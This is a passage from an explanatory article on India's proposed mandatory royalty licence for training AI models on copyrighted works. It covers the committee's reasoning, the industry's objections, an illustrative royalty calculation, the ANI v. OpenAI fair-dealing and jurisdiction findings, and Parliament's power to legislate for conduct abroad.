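Instead of this plan, most technology companies that the committee consulted wanted a broad exception for text and data mining, which would let them train without paying. The representatives of publishers, music companies and other content owners unanimously wanted voluntary licences, which would let them negotiate a price or refuse. ANI offered OpenAI a voluntary licence in 2024.

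The committee thought an exception would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". It also rejected an exception with an opt-out, because small creators may not know how to opt out and cannot easily check whether a developer has complied. Nasscom, the technology industry's trade body, dissented and wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial mining, with a machine-readable opt-out for public pages and contractual terms for everything else.

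The plan is also a change of policy. According to the commentary *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, the commerce ministry said in February 2024 that existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond the fair dealing exceptions. The commentary criticises the plan for creating new rights without analysing the duties and liabilities that would come with them.

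#### Where does it stand?

The plan is not law, so OpenAI owes no royalty now and has no rate from which to estimate one. The public could comment until 7 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*. The committee said a second paper, on AI-generated works and liability for infringing outputs, would follow within two months of the first. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that by October the second paper was months overdue and the committee had gone quiet.

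### How much might a royalty cost?

The working paper's executive summary refers to a "certain percentage of the revenue" without specifying the rate or whether it applies to Indian or worldwide revenue. Which revenue is counted could matter more than the rate.

Suppose a developer earns 20 billion rupees a year in India and 2,000 billion rupees worldwide. The royalty is 1%, news publishers as a group receive 10% of the royalties, and one news agency receives 2% of the publishers' share. These figures are invented, and the example ignores administrative costs.

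| Hypothetical yearly amount | Indian revenue only | Worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | 20 billion rupees | 2,000 billion rupees |
| Royalty at 1% | 200 million rupees | 20 billion rupees |
| All news publishers (10%) | 20 million rupees | 2 billion rupees |
| One news agency (2% of the news share) | 400,000 rupees | 40 million rupees |

If payments were based only on Indian revenue, the developer would pay ten times the damages ANI initially claimed, but the agency would receive only a fiftieth of the amount claimed each year. If they were based on worldwide revenue, the agency would receive twice that amount, still far less than the roughly 633 million rupees ANI asked for its broader licence.

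Indian revenue could also understate use, since many people in India use ChatGPT without paying. Publishers would therefore prefer a calculation based on worldwide revenue. OpenAI could object that it would then be paying Indian copyright owners out of subscriptions sold in countries such as Brazil, for a model trained in the United States.

### Did the July ruling undermine the plan?

Justice Bansal and the committee were both concerned about developers needing many licences, although Bar and Bench reported his remark that this would be "economically unviable" as a departure from the committee's approach. The committee worried that long negotiations and high transaction costs would hold back developers, especially small ones. It concluded that they should have one licence, while he treated the problem as a reason to refuse an injunction.

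A single licence would remove the need to negotiate with thousands of owners, but its price could still be an objection. A royalty of 1% might be affordable even if one of 20% was not. The judge did not consider what a single licence might cost, and he cited no evidence about the cost of separate ones. OpenAI's existing deals with large publishers do not show that it could make one with every website.

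His fair dealing finding is a bigger obstacle, because a developer does not need a licence for copying that does not infringe. Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the plan rejects a broad expansion of fair dealing, but Bar and Bench notes that the working paper did not settle whether the existing exception already protects training. If the July finding survives, Parliament would have to narrow section 52 or require developers to pay even when the copying is lawful.

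### Would the plan need the jurisdiction finding?

If Parliament simply added a licence to the present Act, OpenAI's duty to pay would depend on whether the Act covers copying in the United States. A licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. If the Act does not cover that copying, OpenAI would need no Indian permission to train there and could decline to pay.

Parliament could avoid this by charging companies for selling AI services in India instead of for copying. A new law could require any company that sells an AI system in India to pay a share of its Indian revenue if it trained the system on copyrighted works, wherever the training happened. The charge would then depend on whether a company does business in India, and OpenAI admits that it does.

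Under Article 245(2) of the Constitution, a law made by Parliament is not invalid merely because it operates outside India. In *GVK Industries v. Income Tax Officer* (2011), which arose from an Indian power company's payment to a Swiss financial adviser, the Supreme Court held that Parliament may legislate about events abroad only if they have a real connection with India or a real effect on the country or its people.

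A royalty on Indian revenue would pass that test comfortably, since the customers are in India and many of the works are Indian. India has charged foreign technology companies on a similar basis before, with a 2% levy from 2020 to 2024 on foreign e-commerce companies' online sales to customers in India, wherever the companies' servers were. A royalty on worldwide revenue would be harder to justify, because much of the money would come from foreign customers using models trained abroad, largely on foreign works.

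*GVK Industries* does not help ANI in its present suit. It concerns Parliament's power to legislate for foreign conduct, but the Division Bench has to decide whether Parliament used that power in the 1957 Act. If anything, the case supports OpenAI's argument that Parliament can extend a law to foreign conduct but should do so in clear words.

A charge on Indian sales might also raise the question of whether it is, in the words of Scaria's (2026) title, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright*. If a developer had to pay even when its copying was lawful or outside the Act, the payment would look less like a licence fee and more like a tax whose proceeds go to copyright owners. It would not necessarily be invalid, but the government would have to defend it as a tax or levy, and the United States would probably object, as it did to India's earlier digital levies.

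The jurisdiction finding would still affect the politics of the plan. While it stands, foreign developers have some reason to accept a royalty, because a predictable payment may be better than a series of lawsuits. If OpenAI gets the finding overturned, foreign developers lose much of that incentive. But Indian publishers would then have no copyright claim in India over most foreign training, and Indian developers would be the only ones whose training is still subject to the Act. Both groups would have good reason to ask Parliament for a law that also covers OpenAI.
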